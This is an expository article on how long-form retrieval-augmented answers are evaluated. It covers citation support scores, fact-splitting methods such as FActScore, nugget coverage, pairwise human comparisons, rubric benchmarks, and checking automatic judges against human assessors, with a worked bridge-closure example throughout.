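Suppose a sentence cites passages 2, 4 and 5, which together support it. If 4 and 5 support the sentence without 2, and 2 doesn't support it alone, the citation to 2 is irrelevant and scores 0. If two passages each support the whole sentence, both citations score 1, because Gao and colleagues considered it acceptable to cite a second source for an important claim.

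"Recall" and "precision" have unusual meanings here. Citation recall measures how much of the answer the cited sources support, so a short answer that omits most of the facts can still have a recall of 1.

TREC uses people and a finer scale. In the procedure that Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, describe, a NIST assessor reads a sentence and the passage it cites and chooses one of three grades. Full support (1) means that the passage backs everything in the sentence, partial support (0.5) that it backs some of it, and no support (0) that it backs none. A sentence without a citation automatically gets no support. The scores are

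weighted precision = sum of the grades / number of citations

weighted recall = sum of the grades / number of sentences

Suppose answer B cites the council notice for its first sentence and nothing for its second, "It should reopen in June." The notice fully supports the first sentence, so the sum of the grades is 1. Precision is 1 / 1 = 1 because the only citation supports its sentence. Recall is 1 / 2 = 0.5 because one of the two sentences has no citation.

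Now suppose answer D cites the notice for the closure and the repair schedule for its July date. The schedule contradicts that date, but none of the three grades covers contradiction. An assessor who grades the sentence "no support" gives D (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5 on both measures. Another might grade it "partial", which gives 0.75, because the schedule does support the part about repairs being due to finish. D's recall therefore equals or exceeds B's, although B has the right month and D has the wrong one.

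Some newer checkers use more labels. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a judge model marks each claim as supported, irrelevant, unverifiable or non-factual. But only "supported" counts towards the score, so a claim that the sources contradict scores the same as one they don't mention. The two would be worth scoring differently. When Min and colleagues examined 30 facts from PerplexityAI that annotators had marked as unsupported, a sentence in Wikipedia directly contradicted 13 of them.

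### What happens when a sentence has several citations

Thakur and colleagues let systems cite up to 20 passages per sentence, each typically 500 to 1,000 characters long. That was too much for the assessors to read, so they judged only the first citation of each sentence and used the time saved to cover more questions. Upadhyay and colleagues kept the formulas and this shortcut for 2025.

As a result, precision doesn't penalise needless citations, although it is meant to. A sentence with one good citation followed by 19 irrelevant ones gets full marks. Recall divided by precision gives the share of sentences that have a citation, so the two scores are equal when every sentence has one. One 2025 system had a precision of 0.51 and a recall of 0.31, so it cited something for roughly 60% of its sentences.

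A correct, properly cited sentence that draws on two sources can also score 1, 0.5 or 0 depending on the rule. For example, "The bridge closed because of cracks in two steel girders and should reopen in June" cites the notice and then the schedule, and each document supports half of it. ALCE joins the two documents and gives the sentence 1. TREC's RAG track compares it with the notice alone and gives it 0.5. RAGTIME, a TREC track for reports based on news in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian, gives it 0 because every cited document must support the whole sentence by itself (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*).

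According to Irankhah and colleagues, the 2026 RAG track reduced the limit to three citations per sentence, with the strongest first. Their own approximation of weighted recall averages the grades within each sentence, then averages across sentences, so it would give the two-source sentence 0.5.

### Splitting the answer into claims

Long sentences are hard to grade even when they have only one citation. In the study by Min and colleagues, ChatGPT's biographies averaged 4.4 facts per sentence, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. A "partial" grade treats a sentence with one supported fact out of five the same as a sentence with four.

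Min and colleagues therefore score facts instead of sentences. Their method, FActScore, works like this:

1. Break the answer into atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each. InstructGPT drafted these, and people corrected them.
2. Check each fact against a chosen source. Annotators used the English Wikipedia, and they set aside facts that had nothing to do with the question.
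3. Divide the number of supported facts by the number of facts, and average over all the questions that the system answered.

FActScore (Min et al., 2023) measures the percentage of facts in a model's answer that Wikipedia supports. On biographies of 183 people, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%. Checking by hand cost about $4 per biography, so the paper also presents a program that finds Wikipedia passages for each fact and asks a language model whether the fact is true. Errors became more common towards the end of a biography, which a test with short answers couldn't have revealed.

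FActScore assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come fairly close to meeting these assumptions. Min and colleagues say the method is unsuitable for nuanced or debatable subjects, so it could handle "Why is the bridge closed?" much better than "Should the council have closed it?"

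FActScore also ignores citations and compares every answer with Wikipedia, so it is closer to a measure of truth than of support. PerplexityAI gave citations for 36.0% of the sentences that Wikipedia supported and 37.6% of those that it didn't, so sentences with citations were no more likely to be accurate.

Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, do the same kind of count against the retrieved text. One prompt asks a language model to turn each sentence of the answer into one or more statements. A second gives the model the retrieved text with the statements and asks for a short explanation and a yes or no for each. The score, called faithfulness, is

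faithfulness = supported statements / all statements

Checking support needs only the question, the retrieved text and the answer, so a developer can do it for any question a user asks. Michaels and Johnson computed their LongEval figures this way. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) also checks claims against citations, using a score called CiteF1, and extends the check to images, audio and video.

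B splits into five claims: the bridge closed, inspectors found cracks, the cracks are in two girders, the girders are steel, and the bridge should reopen in June. The documents support all five, so B scores 1. D has four supported claims and the wrong month, so it scores 0.8. C splits into three claims: the bridge closed, inspectors found no cracked steel girders, and the bridge should reopen in June. The second reverses the main finding in the council notice, but C still scores 0.67 because all claims have equal weight.

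### What splitting costs

The score depends on how finely the splitter divides an answer. D gets 0.8 when split into five claims but 0.5 when split into its two sentences. Two papers that use different splitters can therefore report different faithfulness scores for identical answers.

Splitting a sentence can also remove its main point. "Inspectors found cracks in two steel girders, so the council closed the bridge" might become "inspectors found cracks in two steel girders" and "the council closed the bridge". The sources can support both pieces without supporting the claim that the council closed the bridge because of the cracks, and the resident asked about the reason for the closure.

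Many tools have nonetheless copied the design. *CREDENCE* (2026) lists several, including FASTFACT (2025), AFEV (2026) and SAFE (2024), which looks up each fact on Google. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version of FActScore. Recent work is more sceptical about splitting. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, concludes that splitting involves a trade-off between gains in accuracy and added noise, and that none of the methods it covers has a criterion that guarantees a split will preserve the truth of the original claim.

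*The Warrant Gap* (2026) keeps the pieces but adds a final test, in which a passage quoted word for word from the evidence must support the whole original claim. That should catch the missing "so". *ElementCheck* (2026) keeps each sentence whole and uses the entities in it only to direct the checking. This is partly to save computing time, because the number of pieces grows quickly in a long answer. Simple number claims are easier to check. *SoK* describes VeriFin, which compares financial claims with companies' filed data and passes the arithmetic to a solver. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the baselines accepted between 6 and 92.

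### Combining support with coverage

Support scores ignore what an answer leaves out, and nugget scores ignore whether the rest of the answer is sound. RAGTIME combines the two:

sentence support = supported sentences / all sentences

nugget coverage = nuggets stated in a supported sentence / all nuggets

F1 = 2 × support × coverage / (support + coverage)

To apply it to the bridge, we give equal weight to the three nuggets from before (cracks found, in the steel girders, work ends in June). We assume that every sentence cites the right document unless marked otherwise in the table, and that the grader accepts "should reopen in June" as a match for "work ends in June".

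| Answer | Sentence support | Nugget coverage | RAGTIME F1 | Token F1, long reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct, brief) | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| B (correct, complete) | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| B, second sentence uncited | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| C (denies the cause) | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| D (wrong month) | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.94 |

The formula is the same as for token F1, but the ranking is much closer to what the resident would want because RAGTIME counts sentences and facts that someone has compared by meaning, while token F1 counts words. Rewording doesn't lower the score, and neither does an extra sentence if its source supports it. Because of the wrong month, D loses credit for a whole sentence and a whole nugget instead of one word in 18. In the table, B without its second citation gets the same score as D, so this score can't tell a missing citation from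 a false date.

The published F1 scores from human assessment may be too low. The highest is 0.145, for a baseline system whose average support of 0.550 and average coverage of 0.227 would give an F1 of 0.32. RAGTIME computes F1 for each request and then averages, which always gives an equal or lower figure, but the gap looks too large for that to explain. All the human F1 scores are about half of what the averages give, or slightly less, whereas the automatic F1 for the same baseline is 0.56, compared with 0.61 from its averages. The most likely explanation is that the human calculation left out the factor of 2 in the F1 formula. That would halve the scores without changing the order of the systems.

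Human graders did not judge 7,961 of the 25,032 sentence-document pairs because of an error in distributing the work. GPT-5 Mini judged those pairs instead.

### High support without a good answer

The easiest way to score well on support is to say little or to copy. When Gao and colleagues submitted the top retrieved passage as the answer, with a citation to itself, it got nearly perfect citation scores. The problem showed only in ALCE's separate scores for fluency and correctness. In the 2025 RAG track, the system with the highest support, 0.84, had the lowest strict vital recall in the human assessment, and the system with the best recall had a support of only 0.36. The automatic grader gave one RAGTIME system 0.971 for support but 0.009 for coverage, so its combined F1 was only 0.017.

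Safe sentences also help an otherwise normal answer score higher on support. In an example from Upadhyay and colleagues, a sentence that does little more than repeat the topics in the sports request received full support, while a more informative sentence about Jackie Robinson received partial support from the same passage.

FActScore has the same weakness, since it leaves out questions that a system refuses and doesn't reward additional facts. The small versions of Alpaca and Vicuna, two open models from 2023, both scored about 40%, but Alpaca wrote 17 facts per biography and Vicuna wrote 46. Alpaca therefore wrote roughly 7 supported facts and 10 unsupported ones, while Vicuna wrote roughly 18 supported and 27 unsupported. Min and colleagues recommend publishing the number of facts and the refusal rate with the score.

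A system can also improve its precision by deleting citations. Irankhah and colleagues had a model remove every citation it judged unsupported. On their development questions, precision by their own measure rose from 0.725 to 0.926, while recall stayed at 0.731. The sentences remained in the answers, and in the submitted run 24.3% of sentences had no citation. These edits would not inform a reader any better, and they would make weak sentences harder to identify. A system could rewrite or remove such sentences instead.

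Choosing answers by their automatic citation score inflates that score a little. When Gao and colleagues sampled four answers to each ASQA question and kept the one with the best citation recall, the automatic score rose from 75.3 to 83.9, while the human graders' score rose only from 74.7 to 79.3.

Scores also depend on how an answer is divided into sentences. One RAGTIME team's reports reached the organisers as a single sentence of about 10,700 characters with 50 citations, and sentence support for such a report can only be 0 or 1. In the RAG track, an opening sentence that sums up the cited sentences after it gets 0 for recall unless it repeats their citations.

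No support score catches a misleading omission. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate throughout but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. *SoK* treats this as a limit of formal checking, because readers infer more from a text than its sentences state.

### Support rates in 2025 and 2026

A cited source can support a sentence only if it exists. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that 3% to 13% of the URLs cited by commercial LLMs and deep research agents were fabricated, and notes that support is usually scored on the assumption that the cited page is real. RAG systems that can cite only from a fixed collection mostly avoid this problem.

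In the 2024 RAG track, assessors graded 6,742 sentence-citation pairs from scratch. They found full support in 40.8%, partial support in 24.5% and none in 34.7%. Newer figures vary widely. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) tested one small model that writes cited answers from research papers, and at best about 58% of its cited claims were supported by the paper they cited.

| Test | Comparison | Grader | Support |
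|---|---|---|---|
| Upadhyay and colleagues, 17 requests | Sentence with its first cited passage | People | About 0.4 for a typical system, 0.84 for the best |
| Lawrie and colleagues, 34 requests | Sentence with every cited document | People, with a model for about a third | 0.64 for the best |
| Michaels and Johnson, 47 questions | Claim with the cited documents | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.42 to 0.76 across four systems |
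| *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* | Claim with the cited paper | Inference model | 0.58 at best |

Commercial research agents look better in DRBench, a 2025 set of 100 PhD-level research tasks. On this benchmark, *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* reports citation accuracy of 78% for OpenAI Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. These figures can't be ranked against one another because the questions, units, rules for handling multiple citations and graders all differ.

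Lawrie and colleagues conclude that citation accuracy is quickly becoming a solved problem for systems that include reasonable checks, but the human assessment doesn't support this. Their automatic grader gave many systems support scores above 0.9, while no system scored above 0.64 in the human assessment. That figure is probably somewhat low, because the rule for several citations is strict and GPT-5 Mini rejected nearly all the pairs it filled in. Even so, a sizeable share of the citations in the best reports didn't fully support their sentences.

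The study of the small model shows why a support rate should be reported with the share of relevant papers found. The set-up with the best support, 0.58, found only 40% of the papers a good answer should have cited, so the model often cited papers that supported its claims but were the wrong ones to cite. When the study combined the two into a single measure of trustworthy coverage, the result was between 0.22 and 0.33.

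## Judging the answer as a whole by comparison or rubric

An answer can contain every fact on a nugget list, cite a supporting passage for each one, and still be hard to use. Nugget and support scores mostly don't measure relevance, order, emphasis or readability. Adding three well-cited sentences about the bridge's designer to answer B would not lower either score. Neither score would change if the answer opened with the repair schedule and mentioned the cracks only in its last line.

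Checking whether sources support an answer can also miss conflicts between them. Suppose the search also returns a newspaper report that puts the reopening in August. An answer that gives June and cites the schedule is fully supported, but an answer that gives both dates and notes which source is newer would serve the resident better.

To measure these qualities, a person or a judge model grades the whole answer. The grader either picks the better of two answers or checks a single answer against a rubric, a list of criteria usually written for that question.

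### Picking the better of two answers

In a pairwise comparison, the grader sees a question with two answers and chooses one, usually with the option of a tie. Nobody has to define in advance what makes an answer good. If every system is compared against the same baseline, such as a human-written answer, a system's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins.

When systems face one another, evaluators usually fit a Bradley–Terry model. It gives each system a rating R, chosen so that the formula below comes as close as possible to the recorded results:

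P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i) / 400))

*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) describes the usual method of fitting ratings, which counts a tie as half a win for each side. Two systems with equal ratings should each win half the time. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons, and a lead of 400 points to 91%.

Only the differences between ratings matter, since adding 100 points to every system's rating changes none of the predictions. The top system could therefore still be bad. *SABER-Math* (2026), which ranks documents on mathematical topics in this way, warns that a highly ranked candidate may be merely the best of weak alternatives. *LitReview Arena* (2026), a platform where people compare literature reviews, partly addresses this by letting voters mark both reviews as bad and vote separately on five qualities.

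### RAG-QA Arena in 2024

*RAG-QA Arena* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares every system's answers with human-written ones. It starts from RobustQA, a dataset whose references are extracts of up to 16 words from relevant documents. Joining the extracts produces a list of fragments that may contradict each other. For more than 200 questions, one extract began with "yes" and another with "no".

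Annotators saw the question, the relevant documents and the highlighted extracts, and wrote one coherent answer that had to include every extract and cite its sources. Linguists checked 10% of each batch and sent the batch back if fewer than 90% of the checked answers were valid. One question asks whether English readers would understand the word "schadenfreude". The extracts conflict, and the annotator explained that the word has become more common but that most English speakers still wouldn't recognise it.

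The resulting dataset, LFRQA, has 26,000 questions in seven fields: biomedicine, finance, lifestyle, recreation, technology, science and writing. The answers average 60 to 100 words, except in biomedicine, where Han and colleagues reused existing answers of about 30 words.

The grader compares a system's answer with the human answer on truthfulness, helpfulness and completeness, with truthfulness as the main criterion. To test whether a judge model could do this, Han and colleagues had both people and GPT-4 compare answers to 700 questions, 100 from each field. Three people judged each pair, and their majority vote decided the result.

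| Opponent of the human-written answer | People preferred the human answer | Judge preferred the human answer | Correlation | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustQA's joined extracts | 83.9% | 95.6% | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4 | 59.1% | 63.1% | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 54.4% | 59.7% | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3 70B | 65.0% | 71.3% | 0.52 | 0.45 |

Like Fleiss' kappa, Cohen's kappa counts only agreement beyond chance. Agreement is strong only in the first row, where the choice was between a paragraph and fragments, although Han and colleagues call the agreement strong without that limit. On real answers the judge agreed with people only moderately. It still ranked the three models in the same order as people, so its mistakes on single answers seem to have mostly averaged out.

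They then ran 11 models on the 16,000 test questions, with five retrieved passages per question. GPT-4o came first, with a win rate of 36.9% and ties in another 4.1%. If each tie counts as half a win, the human answers took 61% of the points. The formula also gives 61% from the ratings, which were 1144 for the human answers and 1066 for GPT-4o. With ten passages, GPT-4o's win rate rose to 41.3%, the best result in the study.

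Comparing every model with the human answer also saves money, because 11 models need 11 sets of comparisons instead of the 55 needed to compare them with one another. When Han and colleagues added comparisons between models on a subset of the questions, the ranking by win rate didn't change. Even so, judging one model on the full test set cost about $300.

The 41.3% is hard to interpret for two reasons. The annotators wrote from all the documents known to be relevant, while the models had only what the search returned, so some of the losses are due to the search. Han and colleagues also gave the judge no sources, because they worried that long and sometimes irrelevant passages would mislead it. If answer D were compared with the long reference about the bridge, the two would differ only in the month, and a judge without the repair schedule could only guess or call a tie.

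The models in the study are obsolete, and the 41.3% dates from mid-2024. The closest equivalent for 2026 systems is the human comparison in the TREC RAG track, but it rates systems against one another, so it can't show whether they now write better answers than people.

### People comparing answers at TREC in 2026

NIST assessors compared the track's answers side by side in two batches. In the first batch, which covered 17 requests, they judged each answer as a whole. In the second, which covered 25 different requests, they wrote nuggets from the documents before comparing the answers. Zendel, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026*, report the results for two systems they entered. One ran on GLM-5, a model with downloadable weights, and the other on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

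| | GLM-5 system | GPT-5.6 Sol system |
|---|---|---|
| Batch 1: human preference rating | 1212.8 | 1062.7 |
| Batch 1: strict vital recall | 0.853 | 0.892 |
| Batch 2: human preference rating | 1049.0 | 1124.7 |
| Batch 2: strict vital recall | 0.550 | 0.684 |

In the first batch, people clearly preferred the system that covered fewer of the required facts. Its 150-point lead corresponds, on the usual scale, to winning about 70% of direct comparisons. It did better on 13 of the 17 requests, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.006). For a request about school safety, the GLM-5 answer covered a quarter of the vital points and the other answer covered three quarters. The GLM-5 answer still won 13 of its 14 comparisons, while the other won six, lost six and tied two.

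Readability may explain the preference for the GLM-5 answers, but the data can't separate it from tone, structure or other differences between the systems, because the GLM-5 answer was more readable on all 17 requests. The GLM-5 answers averaged 805 words, with 22 words per sentence, while the other system's averaged 951 words, with 35 per sentence. A standard readability formula put them at US school grades of 15.7 and 22.2 respectively. Zendel and colleagues found no sign that the preference was stronger on requests where the readability gap was wider, and length didn't predict it either.

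In the second batch the order reversed, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11). Writing nuggets first may have led the assessors to pay more attention to missing facts. But the requests also changed, so the experiment can't isolate that effect.

Human judgments and nugget scores did agree on one complete failure. On a request about rules for AI in hiring, a reviewing step in the GLM-5 system was supposed to add a citation to the opening sentence. Instead, it returned only that sentence, 21 words long, and the program submitted it as the whole answer. That answer covered no nuggets and lost all eight of its comparisons.

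According to Irankhah and colleagues, assessors rated DM-Lab's lists of facts 975 and 940, well below the ratings of the other two systems in each batch. Zendel and colleagues also help to explain why DM-Lab's nugget recall was much lower on automatic lists than on lists that people wrote. The same model, GPT-6.1 Sol, graded the answers against both kinds of list, so the lists must account for the gap. The median system's recall also fell, from 0.488 on the human-written lists to 0.155 on the automatic ones.

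### Votes for length and formatting

In ordinary chat comparisons, people tend to prefer longer answers with more formatting. Leaderboards such as Arena.ai correct for this by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry model, and *RSI Arena* (2026) uses the same approach:

P(A beats B) = σ(ln 10 × (r_A − r_B) + γ · z)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, r is a system's rating on this scale, and z lists the differences in style between the two answers. For each feature f, the difference is (f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B), so an 800-word answer against a 400-word one gives 0.33 for length before rescaling. The fit estimates γ, the weight voters gave each feature, so the ratings reflect voters' preferences with the effect of these style differences removed.

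This correction is riskier for RAG answers than for chat. A research answer may be longer because it covers more of the question, and the correction can't separate those extra words from padding, so it may remove credit the answer earned. At TREC in 2026, the preferred answers in the first batch were the shorter ones, which suggests that assessors who read thousand-word reports are less easily impressed by length. Judge models also have biases, such as favouring the answer in a particular position.

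### A rubric for the bridge

For a rubric, the author writes down what a good answer to this question should do and what it should avoid, then gives each criterion a number of points. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchRubrics*, use weights from −5 to +5. Criteria at 4 or 5 points are mandatory, the rest are optional, and negative weights penalise mistakes. The score is

score = sum of (weight × grade) / sum of the positive weights

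where the grade is 1 if the answer meets the criterion, 0.5 if it partly does, and 0 if it doesn't. For a negative criterion, a grade of 1 means that the answer made the mistake.

A small rubric for the resident's question might look like this.

| Criterion | Weight | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives cracked steel girders as the reason for the closure | +5 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives June as the expected end of the work or closure | +4 | 1 | 0 |
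| Gives the reason before the date | +2 | 1 | 1 |
| Makes clear that the date is only planned | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives a wrong date | −4 | 0 | 1 |

The positive weights add up to 12. B scores 12 / 12 = 1.00, and D scores (5 + 2 + 1 − 4) / 12 = 0.33. In most of the other scores in the bridge example, D's "July" counts as a small slip or a missing fact, but the rubric's author decided that a wrong date is nearly as bad as a missing reason.

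Another author might make the date worth only 1 point, with no penalty for getting it wrong, and D would then score 8 / 9 = 0.89. The score also depends on the grader. B says that the bridge closed "after" inspectors found cracks but doesn't say that the cracks caused the closure, so a strict grader might give half credit for the reason, which would lower B to 0.79 on the original rubric.

### HealthBench and the deep-research benchmarks

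OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) applied this method on a large scale. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that it has 5,000 health conversations, most of them synthetic, and 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and GPT-4.1 checks responses against them. The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, communication, awareness of context and following instructions. Two subsets are often reported separately. According to *Medmarks* (2026), one uses 34 criteria, validated by several physicians, for critical behaviour such as referring someone to emergency care. The other contains 1,000 hard examples on which the leading models of the time scored below 32%. A later version, HealthBench Professional, has 525 cases based on clinicians' questions. *InclusionMed* (2026) explains that its score is adjusted for response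 length because length can influence automatic grading.

HealthBench doesn't test retrieval. The benchmarks closest to RAG are those for deep-research agents, which search the web many times and write long reports with citations.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Criteria | Who writes them | How the score works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench (2025) | 100 | About 25 per task | A language model | Marks relative to a reference report |
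| ResearchRubrics (2025) | 101 | 2,593 in total | People | Weighted points, with penalties |
| DeepResearch Bench II (2026) | 132 | 9,430 in total | Program drafts from expert articles, revised by people | Share of criteria passed |
| ResearchQA | 21,400 | About 7.5 per question | Mostly drawn from survey papers | Share of criteria met |

The ResearchQA figures come from *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026). DeepResearch Bench is the DRBench that supplied the citation figures for commercial agents in the section on support. Its rubric score covers comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability. The judge marks a report and a reference report on the same criteria, and the final score is

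100 × report's marks / (report's marks + reference's marks)

A score of 50 therefore means the report is as good as the reference, so the method is a comparison as well as a rubric. Meituan's LongCat team (2026) notes in *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* that the references are reports that Google's research agent wrote in April 2025. The formula also compresses the top of the scale, so if a reference earns 80% of the available marks, a perfect report scores only 55.6.

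The LongCat team tested their own agent against three commercial products, accessed through the companies' own apps. The figures date from September 2026.

| System | DeepResearch Bench | DeepResearch Bench II | ResearchRubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (3.7 Flash) | 50.21 | 46.72 | 64.92 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 54.95 | 47.16 | 74.21 |
| Claude (Opus 5) | 53.43 | 48.18 | 72.91 |
| LongCat | 55.25 | 51.35 | 79.83 |

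On DeepResearch Bench, ChatGPT's reports scored roughly a fifth higher than the 2025 references. LongCat's lead of 0.30 there is too small to mean much, and two systems on the public leaderboard scored higher, the best at 55.99. The scores don't all cover the same questions, because the team left out reports without completed grades. Claude's ResearchRubrics figure comes from outside the study. On the LongCat team's private benchmark, ChatGPT came first.

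Progress since 2025 is clearer. When Sharma and colleagues published ResearchRubrics, the best agent, Gemini's, scored 67.7% with partial credit and 61.5% without. OpenAI's agent scored 59.7% without partial credit, and the newer ChatGPT scored 74.21 under the same grading. The 2025 agents failed most often by leaving out things the user hadn't explicitly asked for but would expect, and by listing findings without connecting them. These two problems accounted for 45% to 50% of failures.

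Scores for separate qualities can be more useful than totals. On DeepResearch Bench II, the four systems passed 81% to 87% of the criteria for presentation but only 42% to 46% of those for recalling information. On DeepResearch Bench, LongCat ranked first overall but below ChatGPT and Claude for readability, and its developers acknowledge that its reports can be long, dense or repetitive. Someone who cares most about readability might reasonably choose ChatGPT over LongCat.

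### Who writes the criteria

A rubric makes its writer's opinions visible, which is useful, but they are still opinions. Physicians wrote HealthBench's rubrics. The "experts" who wrote the rubrics for ResearchRubrics had strong technical backgrounds and were good at designing tasks, but they weren't necessarily specialists in the subject of each question. Three worked on each rubric, one drafting and two reviewing. Even a large group of specialists can miss things. *ClinConsensus*, which has 30 criteria for each of 2,500 Chinese medical cases, notes that HealthBench doesn't cover guidelines specific to China.

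Language models can write rubrics much more cheaply, and *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) also uses model-written rubrics to train search agents. But models seem to edit human-written criteria poorly. When Sharma and colleagues had a model expand their human-written criteria with qualifiers and examples, agreement between the judge model and human graders fell by 15 to 22 points out of 100, probably because the longer wording changed what the criteria meant. Adding short examples without rewriting the criteria raised agreement by one to four points.

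Rubrics also favour longer answers, for the same reason nugget recall does, although negative criteria can offset this. Sharma and colleagues found modest correlations between length and score, 0.24 to 0.28 for two of the three agents. They couldn't tell whether longer answers scored higher because they contained more useful detail or because the judge was biased towards length. In the 2026 RAG track, the correlation between length and nugget coverage within a request averaged 0.42 in the first batch and 0.72 on the second batch's automatic lists.

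### Choosing between them

Whether to compare answers or score them against a rubric depends mostly on the decision being made. A city choosing between two RAG systems should have residents compare answers to real questions, in random order and with the sources open beside them. This measures what residents prefer, including qualities that nobody thought to write down, but it doesn't show whether either system is good enough to launch.

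For that, the city needs a rubric with mandatory criteria, and it should check those separately from the total score. Sharma and colleagues point out that an answer scoring 60% could lack something essential or only lack polish. For example, one answer about the bridge could score 60% because it leaves out the reason for the closure, and another because it omits several optional details. A rubric also shows developers what to fix, while a lost comparison shows only that someone preferred the other answer.

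If the budget allows, it is better to use both nugget scores and votes, as the TREC track does. On the school-safety request, developers with only the nugget scores would have preferred an answer that human readers liked much less, and with only the votes, they wouldn't have known that the popular answer left out most of the vital points.

Dietz, Farzi and colleagues (2026) combine pairwise comparison with rubric grading. They start with pairwise preferences, extract checkable facts from pairs of winning and losing answers, and grade every answer against the resulting list. The criteria therefore come from differences that mattered in actual comparisons, not from a rubric writer's guess. However, a bias in the preferences can pass into the criteria, where it is harder to notice.

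## Testing an automatic scorer against human judgement

Language models now make most of the judgements behind nugget, support and rubric scores, and a results table doesn't show how often they are wrong. Anyone relying on such a score should first compare the scorer's judgements with people's on a sample of the answers it has to grade.

### The procedure

1. Pick questions at random from the kind the scorer will face, and collect every system's answers to them.
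2. Have people grade the answers without knowing which system wrote them or what the scorer gave them. Two people should grade at least part of the sample separately.
3. Compare the scorer with people answer by answer, using Cohen's kappa.
4. Compare them system by system, using Kendall's tau.
5. Put an interval around both figures.
6. Repeat the check when the judge model, its prompt or the systems change.

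The sample used to test a scorer should resemble the real task. In the RAGTIME track, Lawrie and colleagues tested how well GPT-5 Mini judged whether a document supports a sentence. On a balanced sample of 1,000 sentence-document pairs, its precision and recall were both about 0.81. They then used it to judge the pairs that people had missed, and it rejected nearly all of them. Most of those citations may have been bad, but we can't tell from its results on a balanced sample.

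Blind grading matters because people drift towards a grade they have already seen. Thakur and colleagues compared GPT-4o's support grades with those of NIST assessors in the 2024 RAG track. Assessors who graded from scratch agreed with GPT-4o in 56% of cases. On a separate set of questions, assessors saw GPT-4o's grade first, and agreement rose to 72%. The different questions may explain some of the rise, but showing assessors the machine's grade first is likely to inflate agreement.

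### What kappa and tau measure

Kappa corrects raw agreement for luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Of the pairs that assessors graded from scratch, GPT-4o graded 46.1% as full support, 35.9% as partial support and 18.0% as no support. The assessors' figures were 40.8%, 24.5% and 34.7%. GPT-4o and the assessors agreed on 56% of the pairs. Two graders assigning grades at random in these proportions would agree on 34%, so kappa is (0.56 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34) = 0.33.

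Tau is the number of pairs of systems that both methods put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If there are no ties, the share of reversed pairs is (1 − tau) / 2, so a tau of 0.8 means that one pair in ten is reversed. GPT-4o's support scores ranked 45 submissions much as the assessors did, with a tau above 0.79, even though the model disagreed with them on almost half of the individual grades.

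Suppose three systems, P, Q and R, each answer 100 questions from city residents, and people accept 80, 60 and 40 of the answers, respectively. Judge 1 misjudges a quarter of the good answers and a quarter of the bad ones. Judge 2 makes no mistakes on P and Q, but R writes long answers, and judge 2 accepts 45 of R's 60 bad ones.

| | People | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted answers, P | 80 | 65 | 80 |
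| Accepted answers, Q | 60 | 55 | 60 |
| Accepted answers, R | 40 | 45 | 85 |
| Agreement with people | | 75% | 85% |
| Kappa | | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| Tau | | 1 | −0.33 |

Judge 1 rejects 20 of P's 80 good answers and accepts 5 of its 20 bad ones, so it counts 65 answers as good. Its mistakes partly cancel within each system, so it ranks all three correctly, but a resident who relied on a single verdict would be misled a quarter of the time. It also halves the gaps between systems, from 20 points to 10, so it needs more questions to detect a small difference. Judge 2 is more accurate on single answers but ranks the worst system first.

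Splitting the errors by system shows the problem. Judge 1 accepts 25% of the bad answers from each system, while judge 2 accepts none from P and Q but 75% from R.

The bootstrap is a simple way to get the intervals. A program draws questions at random from the sample, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the sample contains, then recomputes kappa and tau. It does this about a thousand times and keeps the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. It draws questions instead of single answers because answers to a hard question tend to fail together. If the 300 answers in the example were independent, judge 1's kappa of 0.49 would have an interval of roughly 0.39 to 0.59. With three systems and no ties, tau can only be −1, −0.33, 0.33 or 1, so a team with two or three systems learns more by checking whether people and the judge find a similar gap between the systems.

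### Comparisons with assessors at TREC

Pradeep and colleagues ran this kind of test on nugget scores from 2024 for 45 submissions, using GPT-4o to write the nugget lists and grade the answers. They compared the fully automatic strict vital recall with scores from nuggets that people had edited and graded. Tau was 0.887 across submissions but averaged only 0.490 within a single question. When GPT-4o graded answers against the human-edited lists, the within-question average rose to 0.662, so a good part of the disagreement came from the lists. They conclude that the automatic method is good enough to compare systems but inadequate for debugging individual answers.

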